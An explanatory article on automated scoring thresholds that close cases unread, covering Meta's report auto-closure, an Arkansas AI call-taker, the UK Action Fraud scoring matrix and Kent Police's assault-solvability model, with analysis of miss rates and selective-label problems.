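# Automatic Thresholds That Close Cases Without Human Review

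## How a score can close a case

Organisations that receive more cases than their staff can read often sort them by computer first. The cases may be crime reports, insurance claims, medical images or visa applications. Each case is processed on arrival by a classifier, a rule or statistical model that turns the facts of the case into a score or a category. Somebody has chosen a threshold, the score at which the treatment of a case changes. Some systems use automatic closure, in which cases on one side of the threshold go to a person and the system marks the rest as finished without anyone opening the file. The most familiar example is the spam filter. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Council of Europe report first published in 2018, gives spam filtering as an example of a fully automatic decision.

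In an invented example, a city housing office receives tenants' complaints through an online form and scores them from a table of points. Ticking the box for a gas or electrical fault adds four points, a child under five in the home adds three, an earlier complaint about the same address adds two, and a photograph adds one. The manager has set the threshold at four because that leaves about as many complaints as the inspectors can read. A tenant with a small child reports damp in a bedroom. She attaches no photograph, but writes in the comments field that water is running down the wall behind a socket. The table gives no points for written comments, so her complaint scores three. The system changes its status to "closed" and emails her a leaflet about ventilation. An inspector who read her comment would have visited that week.

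Few people would call that table artificial intelligence, and automatic closure does not require AI. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, gives credit scoring as an example of automated decision-making that can work without AI. In 2022, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt warned in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, that AI laws covering only systems built from data will leave gaps, because fixed rules can also affect what happens to people.

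### Four uses of one score

The housing office could instead have shown the same points to an inspector as advice, used them to rank the cases, or made a high score trigger a visit. Officials tend to call all of these uses "triage". In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a study of European migration systems, Palmiotto (2024) objects to using the word for tools that flag people as suspects, because it draws attention away from the consequences for those people.

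With an advisory score, a person reads the case, sees the number and decides. How much the person adds varies. The Council of Europe report describes officials who "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack time, context or skill, and it calls the tendency to follow a computer's advice automation bias. By contrast, *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that racial and social disparities in investigations were smaller when staff used a score than they would have been with the score alone, although some of the estimates were imprecise. What the person reads also matters. Since 2018, Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook to condense visa files into simplified views. The department describes it as an Excel-based tool that makes no decisions. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) recounts lawyers' complaints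 that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version instead of the whole application.

A score can also order a queue, which determines who reads a case or when. After Brexit, the United Kingdom received more than 7.2 million applications from European residents who wanted to stay, and an automated system assigned them to caseworkers, sending more complex files to more senior officers. The European Commission regards such tools as low risk because an official who receives the wrong file can pass it on. Palmiotto counters that in a hospital emergency room, a patient who gets a green code instead of a red one may come to serious harm before anyone corrects the mistake. Under an earlier British visa tool, applications from certain nationalities took longer and were more likely to be refused. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications,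 not to decide them", but dropped it in August 2020, before a court could hear a challenge to it.

Some scores require a person to review the case. Since 2019, the Home Office has sorted couples who register to marry into green and red categories to detect sham marriages. A red rating can lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days. This can be harsh on an innocent couple, but an investigator meets them and has a chance to discover that the rating was wrong.

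Systems that close some cases automatically often send the rest to human review. The rules for ETIAS, the European Union's travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa, provide for both. Software compares each application with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk profiles. If it finds a match, national officials examine the application by hand; otherwise, the system issues the authorisation without any official reading it. Norway's immigration directorate likewise automated only the approvals of family residence and citizenship applications. Such closures favour the applicant, who has little reason to complain even if the approval was a mistake. The tenant in the housing office does have a reason to complain, but only if she realises that no one read what she wrote.

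Automatic closure differs in kind from the other uses of a score because nobody is there to stop a wrong score from taking effect. When the score is only advice, an inspector who disagrees can ignore it, and her override leaves a record that helps the office find errors in its table. A better classifier would make fewer errors, but there would still be no inspector to notice the ones that remain.

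An inspector who never departs from the score is not much of a safeguard either, so some advisory systems are closer to automatic closure than their owners admit. That does not make automatic closure safer. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, add that a process with adequate human input overall can still leave some people with none, and that an early automated step can rule out an outcome before any human is involved. An organisation can therefore truthfully state that its staff consider every case they receive, without mentioning the cases that never reached them.

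A common compromise is to set two thresholds and have people review only the cases that score between them. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) tested this on legal clauses. One tuned version decided 98.6% of the test clauses automatically and got 1.2% of those wrong. Software that decided every clause automatically already had an error rate of about 1 to 3%, so sending the doubtful ones to people changed the error rate only slightly. Most of the errors must have been in clauses whose scores looked safe.

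### Queues that nobody finishes

When a review queue is too long to finish, cases can close even if no threshold has been set for closing them. Facebook and Instagram have worked this way. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against content decisions by their owner, Meta, described the process in a case about a post from Iraq that targeted a Syrian activist. Meta ranks user reports by signals such as how widely a post is spreading and how severe the suspected violation is. If no reviewer reaches a report within 48 hours, it closes automatically. One user reported the post three times in February 2023, and all three reports closed unread. After the Board took up the case, Meta reviewed the post and removed it for breaking its rules on bullying and harassment.

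The score below which reports went unread depended on how far Meta's reviewers had got when the 48 hours ran out, so nobody had to choose it, and it would shift with staffing and the volume of other reports. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech*, Meta began closing reviews automatically in early 2020, during the pandemic, to free its reviewers for high-risk reports. The practice has not entirely ended. In a June 2026 decision, the Oversight Board described a reportedly AI-generated video of a woman, posted in September 2025. Within a day, Meta's software had flagged the video as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but it did not get priority for human review. Two users then reported it and one of them appealed, but no one at Meta reviewed it.

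Human review would not have changed the outcome of every such case. In one case covered by Engadget, users reported a post six times. Software closed four of the reports, and human reviewers read the other two and also found no violation.

### Counting what a threshold loses

Suppose the housing office receives 10,000 complaints a year and 200 of them deserve an inspection. The base rate, the share of incoming cases that deserve action, is then 2%. Suppose also that the points table passes 90% of the deserving complaints to a person (its sensitivity) and closes 70% of the others (its specificity).

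| | Passed to a person | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve action | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Do not deserve action | 2,940 | 6,860 | 9,800 |
| Total | 3,120 | 6,880 | 10,000 |

The 6,880 closed complaints are the closed set, and the 20 among them that deserved action are misses. The miss rate divides the misses by all 200 cases that deserved action, which gives 10%. The false omission rate divides them by the 6,880 cases in the closed set, which gives about 0.3%.

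So the manager can correctly report that 99.7% of the closures were right, but most of that figure comes from the base rate. If the office closed 6,880 complaints at random, 98% of those closures would be right, because 98% of all complaints need no inspection. Random closure would lose about 138 of the 200 deserving complaints, while closure by the points table loses 20. The table is clearly useful, but the improvement from 98% to 99.7% hardly shows how much. The percentage would also fall only slightly if the table got much worse. With a sensitivity of 50%, the office would lose 100 deserving complaints, five times as many as before, and 98.6% of its closures would still be right.

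The miss rate is what matters to a tenant with water behind the socket, because it is the chance that the office will discard a complaint like hers. The false omission rate is useful for estimating how many closed complaints staff would have to read to find one miss, which here is about 344. Whether 20 misses are acceptable in return for leaving 6,880 complaints unread depends on how much harm a miss does and what the inspectors do with the time saved. The threshold should be based on those same considerations.

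All of this requires a complete table, which an office that closes cases automatically cannot produce. Its records show that staff read 3,120 complaints and found 180 that deserved a visit, and that the system closed the other 6,880. They do not show that 20 of those 6,880 also deserved a visit, because no one read them. Judged by those records alone, the points table has a miss rate of zero, because the only complaints known to deserve a visit are ones it sent to staff.

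Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-attack prediction, defines it as occurring when an outcome becomes known only if somebody made an earlier decision, such as ordering a test. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, in which only selected patients receive the definitive test, which can make a diagnostic method look better or worse than it is.

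More data of the same kind does not fix this problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a decision-maker, such as a lender, who learns the true outcome only for the people it accepts and keeps refitting its model to those outcomes. In a small mathematical example, the model accepts one type of applicant, and every accepted applicant turns out well. Each refit then pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, because there are no outcomes from the rejected group to correct it. The housing office would have the same problem if it revised its points table each year using the complaints its inspectors had read. To find the cases it had wrongly closed, it would need people to read an audit sample, drawn at random from the closed cases, or it would have to learn of them from outside events, such as a fire.

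### The call-taker in Craighead County

In September 2026 the police in Jonesboro, Arkansas, put an AI call-taker named Lezle on their non-emergency telephone line. KASU's *Jonesboro Police Introduce AI Call Taker For Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) says that Lezle is meant to help dispatchers prioritise emergency calls. Jonesboro Right Now reported at the launch that Lezle asks for a name and number, then a series of questions. It can then transfer the caller to another office, text a link to an online form, or enter the call into the system so that an officer can go out. Lezle's output is a category rather than a number like the housing office's, but the effect is similar because some callers reach a person and others do not.

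Nearly two months later, the local broadcaster K8 News reported on the results, which Taylor relays in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*. Lezle had taken close to 5,000 calls and handled over half of them without a dispatcher. Many were questions about records or warrants, where little can go wrong. But at first it also told some people who had been in car crashes to file a report online, although the county sends an officer to every crash. Callers are transferred to a dispatcher at once if they use certain words, including "emergency", "breathing" and "fire", but someone describing a dented car and a blocked lane might use none of them.

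The 56% in the title measures work saved over thirty days, and sending more crash callers to the online form would not have lowered it. Taylor gives no count of those callers. Dispatchers can report only the errors they learn of, which their administrators then correct or refer to the programmer. The police department had promised that during the two-day trial at the start of September, dispatchers would monitor the system at all times and could take over a call. At an emergency centre in Idaho, a call-taker named AI Annie handles 62% of non-emergency calls without a transfer. East Idaho News quotes the centre as saying that staff review every call AI Annie handles for accuracy before they send anyone out.

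## Fraud reports that no police reviewer read

From 2013 to 2025, police in England, Wales and Northern Ireland used automatic closure on a national scale. They sent most fraud victims to Action Fraud, which took reports by telephone and online. Local forces handled cases directly only in a few situations, such as when the fraud was still going on or officers could trace a suspect nearby. Action Fraud had no power to investigate and passed its reports to the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, where staff called crime reviewers looked for cases with enough leads to send to a local force. The City of London Police, the lead force for fraud, ran both bodies.

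There were too few reviewers to read everything, so software chose for them. In 2013 more than half of the reports never reached one.

### How Know Fraud chose

If two victims gave the same bank account number or suspect's name, the software, Know Fraud, linked their reports into a network. It then scored each network using a table of points called the scoring matrix. Points came from details that might identify the offender, such as a bank account, a telephone number or a vehicle registration, according to the Home Office study *The scale and drivers of attrition in reported fraud and cyber crime* (Scholes, 2018). A fraud network with at least 15 points joined the queue for a reviewer. The threshold was 5 for cyber-dependent crimes, which are offences such as hacking that require a computer.

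The matrix was a rough guide to how easily police could trace the offender, which a tool in Kent later tried to estimate for assaults. A second set of rules sent some cases to a reviewer whatever their score. The bureau called these the manual review criteria, although software applied them automatically. They covered any fraud with a loss of £100,000 or more and any cyber-dependent crime with a loss of £500 or more. They also covered frauds by employees, because the victim almost always knows who did it but may not write a report good enough to reach 15 points. The bureau could add a type of crime to gather intelligence on it, as it did with pension liberation fraud, in which victims hand over retirement savings on the promise of early access. After suicides that followed online bullying and blackmail, it began searching the reports every day for similar cases. A reviewer also saw every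 report in which a call handler had judged the victim vulnerable under police guidelines.

A report that failed both tests stayed in the database. Know Fraud kept re-scoring, so a later report with the same bank account could lift both over the threshold. Scholes adds in a footnote that an unread report could also go to the police as part of a network, if it had something in common with cases that had passed. Closure was therefore less final than in the housing office. But a report could be reopened only if the same offender had other victims who gave matching details, and someone who steals from a relative may have no other victims.

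Since April 2014 the official list of crime outcomes has included an entry for cases that the bureau has filed. It covers crimes that the bureau did not send to any police force because its "assessment process" found too few lines of enquiry. The definition does not distinguish reports that a reviewer read and found nothing to pursue in from reports that were filed without being read because they scored 14.

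### What the Home Office measured

The Home Office commissioned the study because so few fraud reports led to an outcome such as a charge or a caution. About 2% did in the six months from April 2013. Scholes drew a random sample of 3,140 of the 115,991 crimes reported in that period, stratified by type of crime, and followed a second group of 1,642 cases that the bureau had sent to seven police forces. In the summer of 2014, researchers interviewed police staff and held focus groups with 12 call handlers and 13 crime reviewers.

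About 44% of the 115,991 reports reached a reviewer. Reviewers sent about 41% of those to a police force or another body such as Trading Standards, and about 16% of the cases they sent produced a recorded outcome. The 16% figure is probably too low, because about half of all forces were not yet returning their results consistently.

Scholes then traced how the reviewed cases in the sample had entered the queue. Only 25% had reached the threshold on the matrix, while 60% had come in under the extra rules. Scholes could not match the other 15% to either route. Reviewers sent on 56% of the matrix cases but only 5% of the rules cases. Scholes concluded that the matrix was far better at finding cases worth investigating and that the rules were using up reviewers' time.

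The contrast is real, but the sample exaggerates it. Cyber-dependent crimes made up 11% of all reports but 28% of the sample, because Scholes oversampled them to have enough to analyse. The bureau had a rule for reading them because the matrix was designed for fraud. Reviewers read 780 of them under the rules and sent on fewer than 1%. With fewer of these cases in the sample, the rules would have accounted for less than 60% of the reading and had a success rate above 5%.

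The percentages do not match the overall totals either. Even if reviewers had sent on every case that Scholes could not match to a route, they would have sent on about 32% of the sample, compared with 41% of all reports. Poor records may explain part of the gap, since 56% of the reviewed cases had no entry in the system where reviewers were supposed to record their actions.

Several of the rules were meant to find people who had suffered serious harm, rather than cases the police could solve. A rule that sends a financially ruined pensioner's report to a reviewer may be worth having even if no police force can find the thief.

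The 56% figure covers only cases above the threshold, so it doesn't measure the miss rate. Reviewers were also bound to agree with the matrix to some extent, because they looked for the same leads. Scholes found that a report was more likely to go to the police if it contained a vehicle registration, a suspect's telephone number or a sort code, which identifies a bank branch.

Later results are a better test, and they were mixed. Cases were more likely to lead to an outcome if they included a suspect's mobile number or sort code, but less likely if they included a suspect's email address, a payee's name or an organisation's telephone number, although the matrix took account of those details too. Scholes did not trust the data enough to publish the size of these effects, and the effects may reflect the kinds of fraud in which such details turn up. Still, they are a reason to doubt that every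 item in the matrix deserved its points.

### Details in the wrong box

In about 5% of the sample, the victim had typed information that the matrix needed, such as a bank account number, in the free-text box instead of the proper field, so it earned no points. If the same share held for all reports, this happened to about 5,800 of them in six months. Scholes could not work out how many of these would otherwise have reached the threshold.

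Victims could add information to a report later, but only as free text, so a victim who found the fraudster's account number on a bank statement a week afterwards could not raise the score. Call handlers knew that some of the reports they took were nearly empty and had little chance of going further. They had to take them anyway, because a handler who suggested that a victim call back once they had the details risked failing an audit of the call.

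The rescue rules had the same weakness. Several of them depended on the type of crime, which victims using the web form had to choose themselves. Reviewers told the researchers that the category for "any other fraud" was full of cases that belonged elsewhere. An employee's fraud filed in that category would not trigger the rule for frauds by employees.

The rule for vulnerable victims applied only to telephone reports, because it relied on a call handler's judgement. People using the web form could tick boxes to say they felt vulnerable because they were at risk of losing money, had been victims before or were regular targets, but this did not send the report to a reviewer. Scholes identified a small group of people who had ticked a box but whose cases no reviewer had read and no police force had reported separately. Some of them may have met the police definition of a vulnerable adult.

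Crime reviewers thought the matrix picked the right cases and its scores were a fair guide, but they also believed there were good cases below the line that they could have developed and sent to a police force. By 2014 the bureau had divided its reviewers into desks for different types of crime, and one desk had decided to read everything that scored zero or more. It soon had a considerable backlog, and reviewers worried that delays would make it harder to recover victims' money. Scholes suggested, among other things, using machine learning to find low-scoring cases that resembled those already coming in under the extra rules, which would have copied the route with the 5% success rate.

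The bureau could not settle the matter from its own records, which did not include an accurate description of the matrix. Its contractor supplied one that turned out to be out of date, and then had to recover the current version from the running system. Bureau staff could look up an individual score and change the thresholds themselves, but they could not easily list all the crimes with a particular score, such as one just below a threshold, and for some data they had to pay the contractor.

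The Home Office's sample could have served as an audit sample, because it was random within each type of crime and included many reports that no one at the bureau had read. But the study gives no estimate of the misses.

### More reports and a higher threshold

Scholes's figures cover the system's first months. *Fraud* (Wallace, 2018), a written answer to Parliament by the then security minister, gives later figures.

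| Year to March | Reports | Also assessed by a reviewer | Assessed only by software | Share assessed only by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 234,201 | 117,179 | 117,022 | 50.0% |
| 2017 | 280,706 | 128,564 | 152,142 | 54.2% |
| 2018 | 294,984 | 113,488 | 181,496 | 61.5% |

In *Rise of the machines*, a press article on these numbers, Nikolova reported that software alone had assessed at least half of all reports in each of the three years. This is correct except for the first year, when the share was just under half, but it understates the share in the last year.

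In the final year reviewers read about 15,000 fewer reports than the year before, although more had come in. *Fraud* (2023) helps to explain why. It is the web version of a report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, on an inspection it carried out between March and July 2018. Reports to the bureau had risen by almost a quarter since 2015, but funding for its staff had stayed the same. Reviewers were up to three months behind, and the bureau had responded by raising the threshold. The inspectors give no date for the change, so it may have come too late to account for much of the fall.

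The threshold was raised because more people were being defrauded, so a report with enough evidence to be read one year could go unread the next. Meta's 48-hour limit had a similar effect on Facebook posts, but for the fraud reports somebody chose the new threshold.

The same written answer contains the sentence "No reports are dismissed by a computer system." The Home Office gave the same reply to a separate question from an MP, who had asked how many reports a computer had dismissed before staff read them. The claim is defensible if "dismissed" means deleted, since unread reports stayed in the database and could still join a network. But it was a misleading answer to someone who wanted to know how many reports no one had read, and the figure of 181,496 is more useful. The later section on the credit score ruling discusses whether leaving a victim's report unread is a decision with legal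 significance.

Getting past the reviewers did not guarantee an investigation. In the year to March 2018, the bureau sent on 53,574 of the 277,561 crimes that Action Fraud had recorded (Wallace, 2019, *Action Fraud*). One force that HMICFRS inspectors visited filed 96% of a month's cases without investigating them further. The inspectors read some of those files and found that most contained good evidence and some named a suspect. A member of the force's staff told them, "If there is an excuse not to investigate it, we will use it." Human triage can therefore be as harsh as a threshold, but because people in that force had handled the cases one by one, the inspectors had someone to question.

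### The debit-card thefts

In October 2019 the British consumer organisation Which? published *Scam victims ignored by police fraud reporting system*, which reported the results of a four-month investigation. It describes a victim who repeatedly lost thousands of pounds from a bank account while away from home and reported this to Action Fraud. In 2018 a retired police officer, whom Which? calls Thomas, spoke to the victim while working for a victim support service. He suspected someone with access to the home. Some of the payments had been made in local shops, where security cameras could identify the person using the card. An inspector asked Action Fraud about the case and found that it had not progressed because it had not met the threshold. Thomas encouraged the victim to report it to the local force, and officers arrested the person he suspected.

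Which? could not establish why the system had rejected the case. It may have done so because the best clues were in the description of what happened. A detective could use the dates of the absences, the local shops and the question of who had a key, but none of these is a suspect's telephone number or bank account. A thief within the household would probably have had no other victims, so no later report would have raised the score.

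The case came to light only because the force was using a spreadsheet of local victims that Action Fraud sent it every month. HMICFRS found another force that used its monthly list only to count the names. The arrest, which may not have led to a conviction, confirms what reviewers told the Home Office in 2014, that some cases below the threshold could be solved, but a single arrest cannot show how often such cases were missed.

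Which? asked Commander Karen Baxter of the City of London Police whether a report could go unseen by a human. She was not sure, but said that reviewers looked at the "vast majority" of the remaining reports in "slower time". The force later conceded in a statement that people might not review a "minority of cases" with no viable lines of enquiry, for instance because the victim had left out details of the suspect, the bank account and the circumstances. Eighteen months earlier, most reports had gone unread. The government had since paid for a new analytics engine, which Wallace (2018) expected to score more reports automatically and identify vulnerable victims better, so practice may have changed, but the force gave Which? no figures that would show whether it had.

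Baxter defended the scoring itself, saying that staff could not go through all 800,000 contacts a year. She also argued that reading everything by hand first would cause the police to miss urgent risks, since some people contact Action Fraud while the crime is still happening and need an officer at once. By then the system searched reports for words connected with suicide, mental health or terrorism and forwarded any matches immediately. It also scored how vulnerable a victim seemed and how fast a network was growing.

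Her point about urgency is a good reason to score every report before anyone reads it, but it doesn't justify leaving the low-scoring reports unread, because reviewers could read those after the urgent ones. The police would have to justify that by the volume of reports, and the figure of 800,000 overstates the volume because most contacts are not crime reports. In the six months that Scholes studied, only about 30% were, and Action Fraud directed nearly half of all contacts elsewhere. Reviewers read 113,488 of the 294,984 reports in the year to March 2018, so reading all of them would have taken about 2.6 times as many reviews. That would still have been expensive for a bureau whose funding had not grown in three years.

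Which? also asked about a claim in *The Times* the year before that the "computer says no" to investigating losses below £100,000. Chief Inspector Paul Carroll, the bureau's head of fraud, insisted that nothing automatically separated out losses above that sum. Scholes's account shows that such a rule had existed, but not as the newspaper described it. A loss of £100,000 guaranteed that a reviewer would read the report, and a report of a smaller loss could still be read because of its score. Carroll may have been right about 2019 if the rule ended when the new engine came in.

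Outsiders had trouble checking any of this. One person used freedom of information law to ask the City of London Police about the scoring system and got no valid reply within the legal limit of 20 working days. The ICO's *City of London Police* (2019), a ruling by the regulator for information rights, ordered the force to respond. Action Fraud (2021) told victims that after triage for "risk, threat or harm", experienced reviewers assessed the "triaged reports", which a reader could easily take to mean all reports. Many victims waited months to learn by letter that there was no viable line of enquiry.

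### Report Fraud

On 4 December 2025 the City of London Police replaced Action Fraud with Report Fraud. The full public launch followed on 20 January 2026, with an advertising campaign themed "Every Report Counts". In 2022 a parliamentary committee had called Action Fraud a "black hole" for victims' reports, according to *Report fraud*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The Record's *As fraud surges, UK prepares to replace its broken reporting service* reported in 2025 that the analysis had run on Foundry, a data platform made by the American company Palantir, since November 2024. The Record's *UK launches landmark 'Report Fraud' service to tackle cybercrime and fraud* adds that the new system works in real time, whereas the old one exchanged data in batches, and that the service now tells victims when their information contributes to an investigation.

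The public descriptions include no commitment to have a person read each report. In its launch statement, the City of London Police mentions a "reporting, triage and intelligence platform" without explaining how the triage works. According to Report Fraud's website, a team called Report Fraud Analysis Services is responsible for assessing reports, but that description leaves unclear how much of the work is automated. Hogan Lovells compared the new account of what happens to a report with the old one and found them almost identical. There is no published threshold, list of scored details or count of unread reports to compare with the 2018 figures.

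Police reviewers probably don't read every report. The Record reported before the launch that officers could not assess the expected volume by hand, so Foundry would compare the reports automatically and help the bureau spot patterns. Nation.Cymru's *'No excuses' for tech firms as new UK fraud reporting service launched* gives an average of 40,000 reports a month, close to the 42,000 that the minister cited in 2018 as the reason for scoring them automatically. The police are now more open about what they can do with so many reports, saying that it is unrealistic to send a detective to every victim and asking people to report mainly so that others can avoid the same fraud.

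A report can serve that purpose without anyone reading it, since software can match a bank account number and the police can ask the bank to act. Such a match would not have helped the victim of the debit-card thefts, but giving local forces access to the data might. Forces complained to HMICFRS that they could not get at the data in Know Fraud, and Which? reports that all of them will have access to the new system. A local officer could then look for cases that the national triage had passed over, if the force gives them time.

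## Assault cases in Kent and the eight-question model

In January 2018 Kent Police, a large county force south-east of London, began scoring minor assaults and public order offences to decide which deserved more work. Its Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT) estimates how likely the police are to solve a case, roughly as Know Fraud's scoring matrix did for fraud. Know Fraud used the information entered on a form, whereas in Kent someone in the control room reviewed each case and answered eight yes-or-no questions about it.

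*The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)* (McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kent Police built and tested the tool. McFadzien was a researcher at Cambridge University, and his three co-authors served in Kent Police, Pughsley as chief constable.

In 2017 Kent Police decided to concentrate on the assault cases it was most likely to solve, because minor assaults take a lot of work and account for little of the total harm from crime. To solve one, the police often have to arrest and interview someone. Recorded violence and public order offences in England and Wales had also doubled in five years, mainly because the recording rules had changed, while the number of charges and cautions had hardly moved. The force applied the eight-question model to each case only after a preliminary investigation, and did not use it for domestic abuse, hate crime or assaults serious enough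 for a charge above common assault.

### From eight answers to a score

To build the model, McFadzien and colleagues compared 482 solved cases from 2016 with 522 unsolved ones. They counted a case as solved if it ended in a charge, a caution, a penalty notice or a community resolution, which settles a minor offence without going to court. Experienced detectives reviewed the files, and the team ignored anything the police had learned after the preliminary investigation, because that information would not be available when the tool was used. The team then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, which left eight questions in the model.

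| Question | Weight if yes | Odds of a solved case multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a named suspect? | 3.464 | 32 |
| Does the victim support a prosecution? | 2.387 | 11 |
| Is there forensic evidence? | 1.904 | 6.7 |
| Did someone report it within 28 days? | 1.606 | 5.0 |
| Is there evidence from a police officer? | 1.413 | 4.1 |
| Is there useful CCTV footage? | 0.676 | 2.0 |
| Is the case linked to others? | 0.629 | 1.9 |
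| Is there a cooperative witness? | 0.380 | 1.5 |

The calculation starts at −6.758 and adds the weight of each question answered "yes". If the total is z, the score is 1 / (1 + e^−z), which lies between 0 and 1. Kent set the threshold at 0.5.

The suspect's name and the victim's support matter far more than anything else. A promptly reported assault with a named suspect and a victim who supports prosecution scores 0.67 and passes. If the victim supports prosecution and there is CCTV footage and a cooperative witness, but nobody can name the attacker, the case scores only 0.15, even though the police might be able to identify the attacker from the footage. A case with a named suspect, footage, a witness and a link to other cases, but a victim who does not want a prosecution, scores 0.499 on the published weights and fails by less than a thousandth.

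Some of the weights are given to three decimal places but are much less certain than that. The data are consistent with forensic evidence multiplying the odds by anything from 1.2 to 39.

McFadzien and colleagues left out whether the victim had been drinking and who had reported the crime. Both facts helped to predict the outcome, but using them would have threatened the tool's legitimacy. They thought it "highly unpalatable" to treat drunk victims differently from sober ones. Leaving the question out removes the direct penalty, but a drunk victim may also be less able to name the attacker, and this still counts against the case in the model. In the full model, the police were also more likely to solve a case if the suspect had been drinking. The statistical evidence for this was stronger than for either of the other two facts, but the final model omits the suspect's drinking and the paper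 gives no reason.

### Advice or a decision

When a case scored 0.5 or more, the software allocated it for investigation. For lower scores it asked the user a second set of questions, which experienced Kent officers had written to catch cases that mattered for reasons other than the chance of solving them. These questions asked whether:

- police records carried a warning marker showing that the victim had been involved in earlier crimes, as victim or otherwise
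- the same suspect had ever targeted the victim before
- the victim had suffered any other crime in the past twelve months
- the victim was entitled to an enhanced service under the national victims' code
- one of the two people held a position of trust over the other
- a named suspect had a criminal history, or was on bail or on licence from prison.

Some "yes" answers sent the case to a supervisor at once, while others did so only in pairs. The software gave one of three recommendations: investigate, close pending further evidence, or send to a supervisor. The user never saw the score, which went into a database with the answers.

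The force and its critics have described this process very differently. McFadzien and colleagues say that the tool advises experienced police professionals rather than replacing humans with a robot. The police inspectorate HMICFRS's report on Kent, *PEEL Police effectiveness, efficiency and legitimacy 2018/19*, likewise describes it as a way to help prioritise investigations. Press reports, however, said that Kent was dropping cases because of an algorithm.

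Each description fits some of the cases. If a case scored low but the second set of questions raised a concern, a supervisor considered the score together with the circumstances and could order an investigation, refer the victim to another service or close the case. For these cases, the system was advisory. But if the second set raised no concern, the force's flow chart leads from the questions to "File" with no supervisor in between. McFadzien and colleagues write that managers settle the best course of action only after reviewing both the score and the circumstances of each case, but according to the chart, this applies only to the low-scoring cases that raised a concern.

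Even those filings differ from the unread fraud reports, because someone had to go through the case to answer the questions and might have noticed something important that none of them covered. Whether that could save the case depended on how free the user was to reject the recommendation. The user also had little information for deciding whether to reject it, because cases scoring 0.499 and 0.01 produced the same message. There may be a good reason to hide the score, since a user who sees 0.499 might be tempted to change an answer.

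McFadzien and colleagues do not report how often users went against the recommendation, so it is unclear how far the tool worked as advice. They do say the tool has the benefit of removing differences between officers, and between parts of the county, in deciding which cases go forward. It can do that only if users mostly follow it, because officers who regularly used their own judgement would bring the differences back.

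Dyfed-Powys Police in Wales sought a similar tool. Its *Specification Schedule*, part of an invitation to suppliers, lists the same eight factors and specifies a score "leading to a decision" to continue or to "finalise without investigation". It also requires that investigators and supervisors be able to override the result, and that the software include an audit function, so a force with such a system could count its overrides.

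It is unclear which victims the tool covered. HMICFRS reported that by 2018/19 Kent applied it to four types of crime, but never to a case with a vulnerable victim, which an officer would always investigate. McFadzien and colleagues describe a process in which a case with signs of vulnerability goes to a supervisor, who may still close it. The force may have tightened its rules, or the inspectors may have received a simplified account.

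### Nineteen per cent, not three

McFadzien and colleagues tested the model on a new random sample of 931 cases from 2016. The police had dealt with these cases before the model existed, so its scores could not have affected which ones they solved. Of the 289 cases (31%) that scored above the threshold, the police had solved 113, or 39%. Of the 642 below it, they had solved 26.

The paper reports those 26 misses as about 3% of all 931 cases. But the police had solved only 139 of those cases, and the model would have screened out 26 of them, so the miss rate was about 19%. The false omission rate was about 4%, assuming that Kent closed every case below the threshold. In practice, the second set of questions would have kept some of the 26 from being closed, but the test did not include that stage.

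The 3% is especially misleading beside the 13% false-negative rate that McFadzien and colleagues report for the cases used to build the model. They correctly calculated the 13% as a share of solved cases (63 of 482). Calculated the same way, the rate for new cases is 19%, so the model did worse on them, but a reader comparing 13% with 3% would think it did much better. The increase may be due to chance, since there were only 139 solved cases among the new ones and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 26%.

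The abstract also says the model correctly forecast 97% of the cases that would not be solved. Of the 792 such cases, 616 (78%) fell below the threshold. The 97% appears to be 100% minus the 3%.

The model was still much better than chance. If Kent had closed 642 cases at random, it would have lost about 96 of the 139 solved cases instead of 26. McFadzien and colleagues also plotted how many cases the model would allocate and how many it would miss at every threshold, so that senior officers could weigh missed cases against the staff they had. Kent nevertheless started using the model with a threshold of 0.5, the usual default, with the option of changing it later.

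### What a score of 0.5 means

A score of 0.5 meant about a one-in-eight chance of solving the case, not an even chance, because of how the team had chosen its training cases.

In 2016 Kent solved 2,804 cases of this kind and failed to solve 21,210. The team used 482 of the solved cases (17%) but only 522 of the unsolved ones (2.5%), so a solved case was about seven times as likely to enter the training data. (The paper's abstract swaps the two sample sizes, but its results add up only with 482 solved cases.) This design, called a case-control sample, is a sensible way to study an uncommon outcome without reading thousands of files. It does not distort the weights for the eight questions, but it does distort the starting value of −6.758, because nearly half the cases in the sample were solved.

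The score can be corrected by converting it to odds, dividing by seven and converting the result back into a probability. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. Dividing by seven gives 1 to 7, or one chance in eight. The typical passing case, with a named suspect and a willing victim, scores 0.67 but has about a 22% chance of being solved. A case has to score about 0.87 before the police are more likely than not to solve it. These figures are approximate, partly because the team found 97 of the cases it drew ineligible and replaced them.

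The inflated scores do no harm if the force uses them only to rank cases, since correcting them leaves the order unchanged. Kent solved about 12% of these cases in 2016, so a threshold of 0.5 in effect separated cases with a better than average chance of being solved from the rest, which is a defensible place to draw the line. The scores are misleading if someone reads them as actual probabilities. A manager would be right to believe that every closed case had less than an even chance, but might not realize that nearly all cases did, including most of those that passed. If an analyst corrected the scores but left the threshold at 0.5, Kent would start closing cases with a named suspect and a victim who wants a prosecution.

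### The first six months

From January to June 2018, Kent Police ran 7,947 cases through the tool. It allocated 3,427 of them (43%), and the police solved 175 of those (about 5%).

That is far below both the 39% in the test and the corrected scores. The allocated cases that went unsolved had an average score of 0.76, which after correction means about a 31% chance of being solved. The police should have solved more than half of the cases scoring above 0.9, but they solved somewhat over 10%.

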